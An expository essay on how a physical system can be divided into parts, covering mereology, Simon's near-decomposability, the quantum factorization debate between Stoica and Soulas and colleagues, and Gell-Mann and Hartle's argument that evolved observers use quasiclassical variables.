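# How observers and evolved systems divide the world into agents and objects

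## One system, many possible divisions

In physics, biology and the philosophy of mind, a decomposition is a division of a whole system into parts, including the choice of which variables count as the parts. Every description relies on one. A zoologist who counts the rabbits in a field has already chosen to count whole rabbits rather than left halves of rabbits, or rabbits together with the turf under them. A rabbit is an individual because it stays distinct from its environment and persists over time. It is also an agent because one can describe it as acting on its surroundings to reach goals. Most other ways of dividing the matter in the field produce no parts that anyone would call individuals or agents, although the laws of physics apply equally to all of those parts.

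Researchers in several fields have asked whether anything makes some ways of dividing a system better than others. Some look for an answer in the system's dynamics, the laws by which its state changes over time. Others look to natural selection, the needs of an observer with limited information, or the requirements of a theory of mind.

### How many divisions there are

There are 15 ways to group four variables that describe a system: all together (1 way), one apart from the other three (4), two pairs (3), one pair and two single variables (6), or all separate (1). Five variables allow 52 groupings, and ten allow 115,975. Mathematicians call these counts Bell numbers. There are 511 ways to split ten variables into just two groups, such as a system and its environment.

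All of this takes the ten variables as given. Once one may also mix them into new variables there is no finite count, as a very small mechanical system is enough to show. Two equal masses *m* slide without friction between two walls. A spring of stiffness *k* ties each mass to its own wall, and a spring of stiffness *c* joins the masses to each other. If x₁ and x₂ are their displacements from rest, Newton's law gives

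m x₁″ = −k x₁ − c (x₁ − x₂)

m x₂″ = −k x₂ − c (x₂ − x₁)

Each equation contains the position of the other mass, so the parts interact. Now add the equations, and then subtract one from the other. Writing S for the sum x₁ + x₂ and D for the difference x₁ − x₂,

m S″ = −k S

m D″ = −(k + 2c) D

The equations for the sum S and the difference D do not involve each other, so described this way, the same system has two parts that do not interact. Let m = k = 1 and c = 0.1. If we pull the first mass aside, hold the second at rest and release both, then after about five and a half swings the first mass has almost stopped and its motion has passed to the second. Later the motion passes back. Throughout, S and D each swing with constant amplitude.

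Other descriptions lie in between. For any angle θ, let u = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ and v = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ. The only term in the energy that contains both u and v is −c cos(2θ) uv. At θ = 0, u and v describe the individual masses, and the coupling is at full strength. At 45°, they are the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂, up to scale and sign, and the coupling is zero.

Choosing the parts that interact least therefore gives the sum and the difference, while choosing the parts one can grasp gives the masses. A hand can close on a mass, but pushing on the difference alone requires touching both masses. Both rules are reasonable. S and D stay separate only if the springs obey a linear law; if the springs stiffen as they stretch, S and D interact too. The parts can be redrawn in either case, and quantum theory allows a similar choice in how to split the space of states into subsystems.

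It is hard to find a definition of "part" that includes the masses but excludes S and D as mere descriptive conveniences. *Behavioral Mereology* (Smithe and Gavranović, 2019) presents a theory by Fong, Myers and Spivak that starts from the set of all possible behaviours of a whole. A part is anything whose behaviour is determined by the behaviour of the whole. (Formally, there is a map from the behaviours of the whole onto those of the part.) Different behaviours of the whole can correspond to the same behaviour of the part. For example, a rabbit's heart races both when it exerts itself and when it is afraid. Two parts are disjoint if every behaviour of one is compatible with every behaviour of the other. If one part's behaviour always determines another's, the second is a part of the first.

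On this account, whether two things are separate parts depends on what one chooses to observe, as the springs show. If "behaviour" means a whole history of motion, one can use the full history of x₁ to solve the first equation for x₂ at every moment, and the reverse works equally well. Each mass is then a part of the other, and only the sum and difference are disjoint. If "behaviour" means position at an instant, the masses are disjoint, because any position of one is compatible with any position of the other.

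### What it takes for a division to be better

The strongest kind of preference between decompositions is intrinsic, where facts about the system alone favour one decomposition, whoever the observer is. Evidence for this would be a rule that takes only the dynamics as input and returns the same parts whatever variables one starts from. For the two masses, "least interaction" comes close, since it leads to the sum and difference from any starting angle. But someone first has to decide that a lack of interaction makes a good part, and a person who wants to pick things up has a reason to decide otherwise. A claim of intrinsic preference is also weaker if its rule needs a threshold or a starting list of variables that an observer must supply.

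Convergent preference is the more modest claim that every observer with certain stated needs and limits would choose the same decomposition, though observers with other needs might not. The best evidence would combine a derivation of the decomposition from those needs with cases in which observers of separate origin arrive at the same parts. If the needs explain the decomposition, changing them should change the parts. Agreement among humans is weak evidence by itself, because humans share an ancestry, have similar bodies and face mostly the same problems.

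Some philosophers think that our shared ancestry undermines our beliefs about objects. Eliminativists, who deny that ordinary objects exist, sometimes argue that evolution would have led us to believe in tables and rabbits whether or not there were any, so the belief is no evidence that they exist. Bagwell, in *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that this argument relies on scientific statements about composite things that persist. Restating those statements in terms of particles "arranged rabbitwise" loses their content, and the available repairs either add a strange new relation throughout the theory or introduce arrangements that look very much like composite objects. If Bagwell is right, eliminativists need organisms to explain the belief in organisms. That is a good reason to think biology cannot do without organisms, but it does not establish an intrinsic preference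 for dividing the world into them.

At the weak end, a decomposition is a conventional choice if people adopt it for convenience and another would have worked as well. We can test this by substituting a rival and checking whether it makes any task harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) uses the example of where Kilimanjaro ends. Along a path from the peak to the plain, it seems absurd that one inch of ground should belong to the mountain and the next inch not. A surveyor could draw the boundary a metre lower and lose nothing, but drawing it through the summit would be a mistake. Convention can therefore settle the details of a division whose broad outline has better reasons behind it.

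People who argue about decompositions also tend to conflate three questions: where a boundary lies, at what scale to describe a system, and which of the bounded things are agents. For an ant colony, the boundary question is whether the colony includes the walls of its nest. The scale question is whether to track every ant or only the number out foraging. Tracking only the number is a coarse-graining, a grouping of many detailed states into fewer broad ones. The agency question is whether the ants, the colony or both pursue goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, predicting a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, is relevant to this third question. Answering one question does not answer the others. A pebble has a clear boundary but no goals, and gas in a sealed flask can be described very well at a coarse scale by its temperature and pressure, even though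 it has no internal boundary worth drawing.

### Measuring dependence in bits

Many proposals about boundaries use a few quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable are removed by knowing the other. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), measures the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable, Z.

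Conditioning on a third variable can remove the dependence between two others or create it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and two friends each write down the result. Their notes have 1 bit of mutual information. Someone who saw the coin land learns nothing more about one note by reading the other, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Now suppose two people each toss a fair coin separately and a referee records only whether the coins match. The two results have no mutual information, but someone who has read the referee's record can work out either result from the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

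In the referee's case, any two of the three variables (two coins and a record) together determine the third. However the three are split into a pair and a single variable, the two sides share 1 bit of mutual information. But any two of the variables are independent of each other, so someone who divides up the system by checking only pairs will wrongly conclude that it has three unrelated parts.

All of these quantities are also calculated from probabilities. For someone who already knew the state of every coin and record, every entropy would be zero and there would be no dependence to measure. If the probabilities describe an observer's uncertainty, rather than something like long-run frequencies, a division based on mutual information can therefore depend on what that observer knows.

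### When parts make a whole

Philosophers have discussed a version of the problem without reference to dynamics or information. Peter van Inwagen's Special Composition Question asks under what conditions two or more material objects compose a further object. The common-sense answer is "sometimes". Iron girders in Paris compose the Eiffel Tower, but nothing has just the Eiffel Tower and the Moon as its parts. *Material Composition*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why it is difficult to say when composition occurs. If contact is enough, two people who shake hands create a new object that ceases to exist when they let go. If contact is necessary, bikinis don't exist, because their two pieces don't touch. Van Inwagen concluded that things compose something only when their joint activity constitutes a life, so organisms exist but tables don't. Ned Markosian holds that composition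 sometimes occurs, but that there is no informative general explanation of when.

An argument from vagueness challenges most views on which things only sometimes compose a further object. Suppose someone fits a hammer head to a handle in tiny steps, and the two compose nothing at the start and a hammer at the end. Either one tiny step makes the difference, which is hard to believe, or at some stages it is indeterminate whether they compose anything. But then it would be indeterminate whether the world contains two things or three, although one can state "there are exactly two things" in purely logical vocabulary that seems to have no vagueness in it. Those who accept the argument conclude that composition happens always or never. Universalists hold that it always happens, so ten partless particles make 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 objects, and the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey compose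 a trout-turkey. Nihilists hold that it never happens, so there are particles arranged dogwise but no dogs. Eli Hirsch has defended a deflationary view, on which the parties mostly speak different languages that use "there is" somewhat differently, so the choice between them is closer to a convention than to a discovery.

None of these positions settles which divisions are better. The universalist David Lewis thought it sensible to ignore trout-turkeys in ordinary talk, but that leaves open why it is sensible. A nihilist needs some reason to have the word "dogwise" but no word for the arrangement of a trout-turkey. If the divisions are conventional, it is strange that people's conventions are so similar. One can ask what makes a division useful or natural without settling what exists.

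### Near-decomposability

*The Architecture of Complexity*, by the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), gave an early and influential answer. It called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the others, and the rooms even out with one another over several days. Each subsystem therefore behaves nearly independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the slower changes.

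To find the subsystems, one lists how fast heat flows between every two cubicles and groups the cubicles so that every flow between groups is below a threshold ε. The choice of ε sets the scale of the subsystems. Atoms can be grouped by bond strength in the same way. Covalent bonds have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10. A threshold just under the strength of a covalent bond therefore yields molecules as the parts, and a much lower one yields clusters of molecules.

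Simon's procedure takes the cubicle temperatures as its variables, but the change of variables used for the two masses works here as well. If a building has eight equal cubicles in three rooms, eight combinations of the temperatures evolve without influencing one another. So "least interaction" does not by itself pick out the rooms. The gap in speed survives the change of variables. Five of the combinations die away within hours, while the other three change slowly or not at all and are nearly uniform within each room. This separation of timescales is the better candidate for an intrinsic fact, though we still need the cubicles to work out where the walls are.

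Simon conceded that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. To explain why nature is still full of them, he told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch if the chance of an interruption were 1 in 100 for each part added.

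Simon's figure for how many times longer Tempus takes than Hora should be closer to 2,000. An assembly of *n* parts takes on average ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p additions, where *p* is the chance of interruption. That is about 2.3 million for Tempus, and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies together. Simon counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten succeed and require ten. This correction matters much less than the value of *p*. At one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora, and with no interruptions Hora is slightly slower, so subassemblies save much time only when interruptions are frequent.

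Simon did not take the number literally either. His lesson was that complex forms evolve much sooner where stable intermediate forms exist. This requires no foresight, because stable forms last long enough to become material for the next step. It gives us reason to expect that complex things once had stable components. It is weaker evidence that those components are still the best way to divide the finished thing, because parts that once stood alone may since have grown together. There are exceptions even among the systems that Simon thought fitted well, such as an economy, where consumption has strong links to most of the other sectors. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, recalls that people began to question the notion of hierarchy once they started applying complexity theory to organisations and other social systems.

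Simon also saw that the observer might be responsible for some of the apparent hierarchy. We might largely fail to notice complex systems without a hierarchy of parts, because following them would take more memory and computation than we have. He did not try to settle whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the rest. He said only that, given the evolutionary argument, the first explanation was at least half the truth.

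## Whether the dynamics of a system single out its parts

This question is sharpest in quantum theory, because the theory's basic ingredients do not specify how a system divides into parts. A quantum system's possible states are vectors of length one in a Hilbert space, and they can be combined to form superpositions. The system's Hamiltonian, an operator whose eigenvalues are its possible energies, determines how its state changes over time. To identify subsystems, such as individual particles, physicists add a tensor product structure, which is a choice of how to split the Hilbert space into factors, one for each subsystem.

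Physicists normally take the division into subsystems from the laboratory, so if there are two atoms, the Hilbert space has two factors. Supporters of Hilbert space fundamentalism think that nobody needs to choose a division, because the subsystems, and even space itself, follow from the Hilbert space, the Hamiltonian and the state. The preference for one division would then be intrinsic in the strictest sense. But these three things would have to fix many parameters. *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (Stoica, 2026) gives a formula for the number of free parameters that covers subsystems of any size. For a split into *n* qubits (systems with two basic states, 0 and 1), the number is 4ⁿ − 3n − 1, which is 9 for two qubits and 1,048,545 for ten.

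### Two qubits, split two ways

Any state of two qubits has the form a|00⟩ + b|01⟩ + c|10⟩ + d|11⟩. If ad = bc, it is a product state, in which each qubit has a state of its own. Otherwise the qubits are entangled. The state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 has ad = 1/2 and bc = 0, and its qubits are as entangled as two qubits can be.

The same four-dimensional space also splits into a "parity" qubit, which records whether the old qubits agree, and a "sign" qubit, which records the sign between two terms:

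|same, +⟩ = (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

|same, −⟩ = (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2

|different, +⟩ = (|10⟩ + |01⟩)/√2

|different, −⟩ = (|10⟩ − |01⟩)/√2

The entangled state is now |same, +⟩, a product of "same" and "+". Conversely, if the first old qubit is 0 and the second is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the old qubits are not entangled, but parity and sign are maximally entangled. Liu and Sun showed in *On the relative quantum entanglement with respect to tensor product structure* that whenever the dimension of the space is not prime, any given state is unentangled under some split. Every state can therefore satisfy the rule "choose the parts that are not entangled", so we learn little about the world by applying it.

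The form of the Hamiltonian changes as well. Let Z be the operator for a qubit's value (+1 for 0 and −1 for 1) and X the operator that flips it. In the Hamiltonian J Z₁Z₂ + K X₁X₂, both terms couple the original qubits. But Z₁Z₂ depends only on the parity and X₁X₂ only on the sign, so parity and sign do not interact. They are the quantum counterparts of the sum and difference of the two masses on springs.

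### Subsystems from what one can measure

Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd (2004), in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, argued that how a system divides into parts depends on the available observables, the quantities that someone can measure. *The entanglement or separability of mixed quantum states* (2012) gives the conditions for two subsystems. Each must have its own algebra of observables (a set closed under addition and multiplication). Every member of one algebra must commute with every member of the other, meaning that the order in which they are applied makes no difference, and the two algebras together must generate every operator on the space.

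The original qubits pass, with Z₁ and X₁ generating one algebra and Z₂ and X₂ the other. Parity and sign also pass. Z₁Z₂ measures the parity and X₁ flips it, while X₁X₂ measures the sign and Z₂ flips it, and both operators in the first pair commute with both in the second. A physical requirement distinguishes the two divisions, which *Geometric Quantum Computation* (2025) describes as the ability to access, control and measure the two sets of observables independently. If the qubits are atoms in separate traps, measuring Z₁ involves only one trap, but measuring Z₁Z₂ without learning the individual values requires a joint operation on both.

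This describes laboratory practice well and explains why people with the same equipment agree about the subsystems. In the terms used earlier, their agreement is a convergent preference. The account doesn't show that the dynamics single out the parts, because the traps and detectors are subsystems that somebody has already picked out.

### Subsystems from the Hamiltonian

In *Locality from the spectrum* (2019), Cotler, Penington and Ranard looked for a criterion for splitting a system into subsystems that does not depend on what can be done in a laboratory. They started from the observation that the Hamiltonians physicists encounter usually couple only a few subsystems at a time. A Hamiltonian is K-local under a given split if each of its terms involves at most K subsystems. Requiring K-locality for a small K rules out most splits of a large system.

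The resulting theorem is narrower than the claim readers have often taken from it, that the Hamiltonian fixes a unique split. *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, 2025) sets out its conditions. The space must have finite dimension, the subsystems must all be the same size, and K must be sufficiently small. There must also be at least one Hamiltonian on the space that is K-local under some split and has no "dual", a second K-local split in which the Hamiltonian has a different form. Under these conditions, almost every K-local Hamiltonian has no dual, with exceptions of measure zero. Nobody has proved in general that the one required Hamiltonian exists, but Cotler and colleagues supported its existence with numerical simulations of cases small enough to compute.

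Duals do occur, for example in a chain of spins with the Hamiltonian J Σ ZᵢZᵢ₊₁ + h Σ Xᵢ, where neighbours interact with strength J and each spin is in a field of strength h. We can define new spins by whether neighbouring old spins agree. Apart from terms at the ends of the chain, J is then the field strength and h the interaction strength, and the Hamiltonian is 2-local in both descriptions. For a chain of two spins, the new variables are the parity and sign qubits.

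K-locality is also only loosely related to locality in space. Soulas and colleagues point out that the Hamiltonian remains 2-local even after adding a coupling between each spin and the spin a thousand places further on. Because k-locality doesn't distinguish nearby spins from distant ones, it leaves much of the ordinary notion of a separate object unexplained.

In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) asked instead which split makes the world look most nearly classical. They note that Max Tegmark had approached this problem, which he called the quantum factorization problem, through the ability of subsystems to process information. Carroll and Singh divide the space into a system and an environment of fixed sizes, and want the system to meet two conditions. First, some of its states should stay almost unentangled with the environment, because a cat in Schrödinger's box ends up in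 about two branches of the quantum state rather than an astronomical number. Second, a variable such as position should follow a roughly classical path without spreading out much.

Their procedure tests candidate splits one at a time, starting each test from an unentangled state in which the system is well localised. The interaction term of the Hamiltonian determines which variable serves as position. One entropy measures how fast entanglement with the environment grows at short times, when the leading term is proportional to t². Another measures how fast the position variable spreads. The split's score is the larger of the two entropies, so very slow spreading cannot offset rapid entanglement. The best split has the lowest score.

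By the "best" split, Carroll and Singh mean the most useful one, and they count a split as useful if it allows a nearly classical description. They also find that a typical Hamiltonian has no such split, so its existence in our world would be a substantive fact about our Hamiltonian. But there may be more than one. In *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) hold the Hamiltonian fixed and search for splits that each allow nearly classical subsystems.

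Zanardi, Dallas, Andreadakis and Lloyd (2024) proposed a rule of minimal scrambling, which favours the subsystems that retain their information longest. For the Hamiltonian J Z₁Z₂ + K X₁X₂, the rule selects parity and sign, since neither affects the other. This division is clear but, as with the springs, it would be odd for someone who handles the parts separately, such as an experimenter with an atom in each trap.

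### Stoica's argument against uniqueness

Suppose a rule takes only the Hamiltonian as input and returns one split. Any transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged must then leave the split unchanged. A Hamiltonian with *N* distinct energies has *N* independent symmetries that commute with one another, because the phase of each energy state can be shifted separately. At most *n* + 1 independent commuting symmetries can preserve a split into *n* qubits. For two qubits, the Hamiltonian has 4 such symmetries and at most 3 can preserve the split, while for ten qubits the numbers are 1,024 and 11. So some symmetry of the Hamiltonian always carries the split to a different one, in which the Hamiltonian has exactly the same form.

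Soulas and colleagues refined Stoica's argument into this version. Stoica counts all the symmetries, whether or not they commute. For two qubits, this gives 4 for the Hamiltonian and 7 for the split, which is inconclusive, but for large systems his count works too.

The conclusion is compatible with the theorem of Cotler and colleagues, because they treat splits as equivalent when the Hamiltonian has the same form in both. Their criterion therefore selects a class of splits. Stoica objects that the members of a class are not interchangeable, because for any two different splits, some state is a product under one and entangled under the other, and entanglement has observable effects. Carroll and Singh's score seems to leave the same ambiguity. Evolving the best-scoring split under the Hamiltonian, as though it were a state, generally produces a different split with the same score.

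Stoica (2021), in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, argued that adding the state to the Hamiltonian does not single out the parts either. If the energies are all distinct, then without any labels the Hamiltonian and the state together determine only a list of energies and the probability of each, which stay the same as the state evolves. A rule that uses only these must therefore return parts that stand in the same relation to the state at every moment. But the relation of real subsystems to the state changes as they interact and become entangled. So a structure built from the Hamiltonian and the state is either not unique or not "physically relevant", Stoica's term for a structure whose relation to the state can differ observably, for instance from one time to another.

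After writing 68 pages to prove a weaker result, Stoica (2026) argued in a few lines, in *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism*, that nothing ever changes if Hilbert space fundamentalism is true. He defines the view as the claim that two combinations of space, Hamiltonian and state describe the same reality whenever a unitary map (one that preserves lengths and angles) turns one into the other. Evolution over time is such a map. It leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged and turns the state at noon into the state at midnight, so by that definition noon and midnight are the same reality.

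### A proposed counterexample

In December 2025 Soulas and colleagues claimed to show that a Hamiltonian and a state can determine a unique tensor product structure. Stoica describes their construction in his March 2026 reply. It requires all the energies to be distinct and the state to have a nonzero component at each of them. Every other vector can then be reached by applying a polynomial in the Hamiltonian to the state, and this polynomial labels the vector without an arbitrary choice of axes. One then specifies, for every label, how entangled each subsystem should be with the rest. The vectors with zero entanglement are the product states, which together determine the split into subsystems.

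Stoica accepts that the resulting split is unique but objects to what happens to it as time passes. He also describes a simpler construction that illustrates the problem. The energy states of a system are fixed except for their phases, and requiring every component of the actual state to be positive fixes the phases. For two qubits, one then labels the four energy states |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩ in order of energy.

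Let the energies be 0, 1, 2 and 4, in units where ħ = 1, and let each have probability 1/4. The state is then (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2, which is a product. The phases change over time, but applying the rule again absorbs the new phases into the labels and returns the same product, so under this rule the two qubits never become entangled.

If we instead keep the split from t = 0, then ad = e^(−4it)/4 and bc = e^(−3it)/4, and the qubits are maximally entangled by t = π, as interacting qubits ought to be. But someone who first applied the rule at t = π would say that the qubits are unentangled then, and the Hamiltonian and the state give no reason to prefer either starting time.

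Stoica argues that Soulas and colleagues face the same choice. They can fix the split once, at a special moment. They can let the specified amounts of entanglement vary over time in exactly the way that keeps the split constant. Or they can accept that entanglement never changes, which contradicts experiment. He says the first two options assume the split rather than derive it.

He also objects to the list of specified entanglements. Any split can be produced by some list, so the choice of list determines the split. By the same standard, he says, one could claim that the electron's mass "emerges" once somebody has fixed its value. This objection seems right, because a rule that can return any split, depending on constants that the Hamiltonian and the state do not supply, is no evidence that the Hamiltonian and the state determine the parts.

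Soulas and colleagues use a different idea of uniqueness. They hold that if a single unitary map turns one complete set of structures into another, the two sets make the same predictions and represent the same theory. On this view, the Hamiltonian, the state and the split only need to be jointly unique up to such maps, and they are when the list is included. Soulas and colleagues took Stoica to deny that any unique construction was possible. He replies that his theorem does not rule one out, and that his original paper gave examples of unique structures, all of them physically irrelevant in his sense.

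Stoica's argument assumes that the rule must work the same way at every time, and that the true split stays fixed while entanglement changes. A defender of Hilbert space fundamentalism might reject the first assumption and apply the rule only at the beginning of the universe. Carroll and Singh do assume that the system starts out unentangled with its environment. But the amount of entanglement at the beginning depends on the split, so we would need to know the split before we could use low entanglement to identify that moment. The defender would have to identify it some other way, using information from outside the Hamiltonian and the state.

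The two sides disagree less about the theorem of Cotler and colleagues. Both accept that it concerns a class of equivalent splits. Stoica thinks it is really about the form of the physical law, which doesn't change over time, so his argument doesn't apply to it. The Hamiltonian may well determine what kinds of parts there are and how strongly they interact. The two sides still disagree about whether that, together with a state, can ever count as determining the actual parts.

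### From space to causal order

All of these proposals take time as given. In *Causality from the spectrum* (July 2026), Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues tried to derive the order of events as well. They work with process matrices, which give the probabilities of outcomes in several laboratories without assuming that one laboratory acts before another. An "agent" here is only an input paired with an output, and has no goals. Some process matrices are incompatible with any definite order among their agents. Kushwaha and colleagues ask whether dividing the process into agents differently can restore a definite order.

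If an agent comes last, nothing depends on its output, so each eigenvalue of the process matrix must occur a number of times divisible by the dimension of that output. Kushwaha and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the sizes of inputs and outputs, the converse also holds if the inputs and outputs may be regrouped into new agents. One can therefore test for a possible order by counting repeated eigenvalues. A well-known process of Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner has no definite order as it stands, but its eigenvalues, 0 and 1/2, occur eight times each. Its outputs are qubits, which have dimension 2, so it passes the test, and a suitable regrouping puts one agent before the other. This does not put the original agents in order, because the new agents mix the original agents' inputs and outputs.

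A random matrix almost never has repeated eigenvalues, so it fails the test. But Kushwaha and colleagues show that in a space of dimension D its expected squared distance from a matrix that passes is at most 2D/(D² + 1), or about 0.002 for ten qubits. This bound alone is weak evidence that large random matrices nearly pass, because the average squared size of the random matrix is also 2D/(D² + 1), and any two such matrices come close in this measure as D grows. Their exact formula is better evidence. It shows that the error depends only on how much neighbouring eigenvalues differ within each block, and in a large random matrix they differ very little. If a matrix has one eigenvalue far above the rest, the error remains however large the space is.

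Passing the test shows only that some ordered division exists. If all the agents have inputs and outputs of the same size, a matrix that passes for A before B also passes for B before A. The eigenvalues do not determine the number of agents either. For example, with three qubit input–output pairs, a matrix whose eigenvalues each occur exactly twice cannot have a last agent with two of the pairs, but it can have three agents in a row with one pair each.

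## Why evolved observers would use predictable variables

Even if the Hamiltonian and the state don't determine how to divide a quantum system, creatures inside the system may have good reason to settle on one description. An organism that can predict its surroundings has an advantage, and most variables definable in a quantum world are useless for prediction. Natural selection should therefore favour observers that track the useful ones. *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology* (Gell-Mann and Hartle, 2018), first presented in 1989, gives the best-known version of this argument.

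They wanted a form of quantum mechanics that applies to the whole universe, which has no outside observer to make measurements. Hugh Everett had shown in 1957 how to treat observers as part of the quantum system. But he did not explain why we use the positions and speeds of ordinary things, out of the vast number of quantities an observer could in principle measure. Hartle (2018) describes this gap, which physicists sometimes call the basis problem, in *The Quantum Mechanics of Cosmology*, a set of lectures from the same period.

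### Histories that can have probabilities

In Gell-Mann and Hartle's approach, a history is a list of facts about a system at successive times, such as "in the left half of the box at noon and in the right half a minute later". A set of histories contains every combination of answers to the same series of questions. In practice, these sets are coarse-grained, meaning that they leave out most moments and variables and give ranges of values rather than exact ones.

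Quantum mechanics does not assign probabilities to every such set of histories. Suppose an electron can reach a spot on a screen through either of two slits. Each route has an amplitude, a number whose squared size would be the probability if there were no other route. If the amplitudes are 0.1 and −0.1, each route alone has a probability of 0.01. With both slits open, the amplitudes cancel and the electron never reaches the spot. The histories "through the upper slit" and "through the lower slit" cannot each have a probability of 0.01, because the total would be 0.02 instead of 0. But if the electron leaves a trace at whichever slit it passes through, the amplitudes no longer cancel. The electron then reaches the spot with probability 0.02, and each history can have a probability of 0.01.

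This loss of interference between histories is called decoherence. Each history α has a component |ψ_α⟩ of the initial state, found by applying a projection for each fact in the history, in order of time. The set decoheres if ⟨ψ_α|ψ_β⟩ ≈ 0 for any two different histories α and β, and the probability of each history is then ⟨ψ_α|ψ_α⟩. A decoherent set is called a realm. The criterion involves the state and the Hamiltonian but not observers or measurements.

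A system usually has many realms, which can be impossible to combine. In a standard example, a particle can be in box A, B or C. It starts in the state (|A⟩ + |B⟩ + |C⟩)/√3, and a later test finds it in the state (|A⟩ + |B⟩ − |C⟩)/√3. The amplitudes for passing the test by way of A, B and C are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3. If we ask only whether the particle was in A, the amplitude for "not in A" is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so it was certainly in A. If we ask only whether it was in B, the same sum shows it was certainly in B. Each question belongs to a decoherent set, but no decoherent set contains both, because the separate probabilities for A, B and C would add up to 3/9, while the actual probability of passing the test is 1/9.

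Supporters of the approach therefore forbid combining inferences from incompatible realms. *On the Consistency of the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* (Okon and Sudarsky, 2013) reports that some critics find this rule ad hoc. Supporters usually reply that the rule is ordinary probability theory, because different realms have different lists of possible outcomes. Either way, all the realms have the same status in quantum mechanics, so something else has to explain why we describe the world with one of them.

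### Quasiclassical realms

The world of everyday experience belongs to a quasiclassical realm. Its histories mostly follow approximate classical laws, with frequent small fluctuations and an occasional large quantum event. The realm is as detailed as it can be without losing decoherence.

Large objects decohere very easily. Gell-Mann and Hartle cite a calculation by Joos and Zeh for a grain of interstellar dust. Even if we specify the grain's approximate position every nanosecond, the faint background radiation left over from the early universe is enough to make the histories decohere, because it scatters differently from each position. Enrico Fermi once asked why we don't see Mars spread out along its orbit in a superposition. We don't because such a superposition would rapidly decohere.

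In a simple model of an object in contact with warm surroundings, two positions a distance *d* apart decohere in a time of about

t ≈ (1/γ) [ħ / (d √(2MkT))]²

where *M* is the object's mass, *T* the temperature, *k* Boltzmann's constant and 1/γ the time that friction takes to slow the object down. For one gram at room temperature and a distance of one centimetre, decoherence is faster than friction by a factor of about 10⁴¹ (Gell-Mann and Hartle round this to 10⁴⁰). The time grows as the distance shrinks, but even at a millionth of a centimetre the factor is still about 10²⁹.

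Different variables behave classically in different circumstances. Gell-Mann and Hartle's main candidates are quantities such as energy, momentum and the number of particles of some kind, averaged over small volumes. The total amount of a conserved quantity never changes, so its amount in a reasonably large volume changes slowly. The volumes must be large enough for their contents to have the inertia to resist random disturbances, but making them larger than necessary omits detail that the description could have kept.

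Quasiclassical realms are a small subset of all realms. Their existence depends on both the Hamiltonian and the initial state of the universe, since most quantum states do not lead to classical behaviour.

### The argument from evolution

Gell-Mann and Hartle call an observer an information gathering and utilizing system, or IGUS. Their examples include people, bacteria and suitably equipped computers. *Equivalent Sets of Histories and Multiple Quasiclassical Realms* lists four features of these systems. An IGUS records regularities in the data that reach it, compresses them into a schema (a kind of model or theory), and uses the schema to describe the world, to predict and to act. The results affect which of several competing schemata survive.

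The argument is that an IGUS will use decohering variables because only they have probabilities, which it needs to make predictions. Among these variables, it will favour quasiclassical ones because they are regular enough for a simple schema to predict. For example, the eyes of a bird that navigates by the stars distinguish between different positions of a star but not between different superpositions of positions, even though the state of the whole universe may well be such a superposition.

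The first step follows almost directly from the meaning of "prediction", but it applies only to systems that predict. Gell-Mann and Hartle mention the physicist William Unruh's suggestion that some adaptive systems might make no use of prediction and function in a highly quantum-mechanical way. They reply only that such systems would be unlike anything we know. The second step is a conjecture about evolution. It is plausible because every known IGUS fits it, but all of them are connected in some way with life on Earth, so they are not independent cases.

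### Comparing realms

Gell-Mann and Hartle explain how to test the conjecture in principle. For each realm, one would add up the probabilities of the histories in which IGUSes appear. A high total in quasiclassical realms and a low one elsewhere would support the conjecture. Comparing realms with different degrees of determinism would show how much regularity an IGUS needs.

A narrower version of the test is limited to the familiar realm and concerns how likely organisms are to evolve to use highly quantum variables directly. Physicists measure such variables, but they use instruments that correlate them with something quasiclassical, such as the position of a pointer.

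Nobody can carry out these calculations, and in *Quantum Cosmology* Hartle thought they were unlikely to become possible early in the twenty-first century. Comparing realms also requires a definition of an IGUS that applies to histories with no resemblance to classical ones, and the four features may not be precise enough for that.

Seth Lloyd's picture of the universe as a quantum computer is a hard case for the argument. It gives the state of the universe only at equally spaced moments. In a suitable set of basis states, each state leads to exactly one next state, so nothing branches after the first moment. This makes Lloyd's realm more predictable than ours, and Gell-Mann and Hartle presume that computer-based IGUSes occur in it with a probability near one. If observers need only predictability, Lloyd's realm should suit them at least as well as a quasiclassical one.

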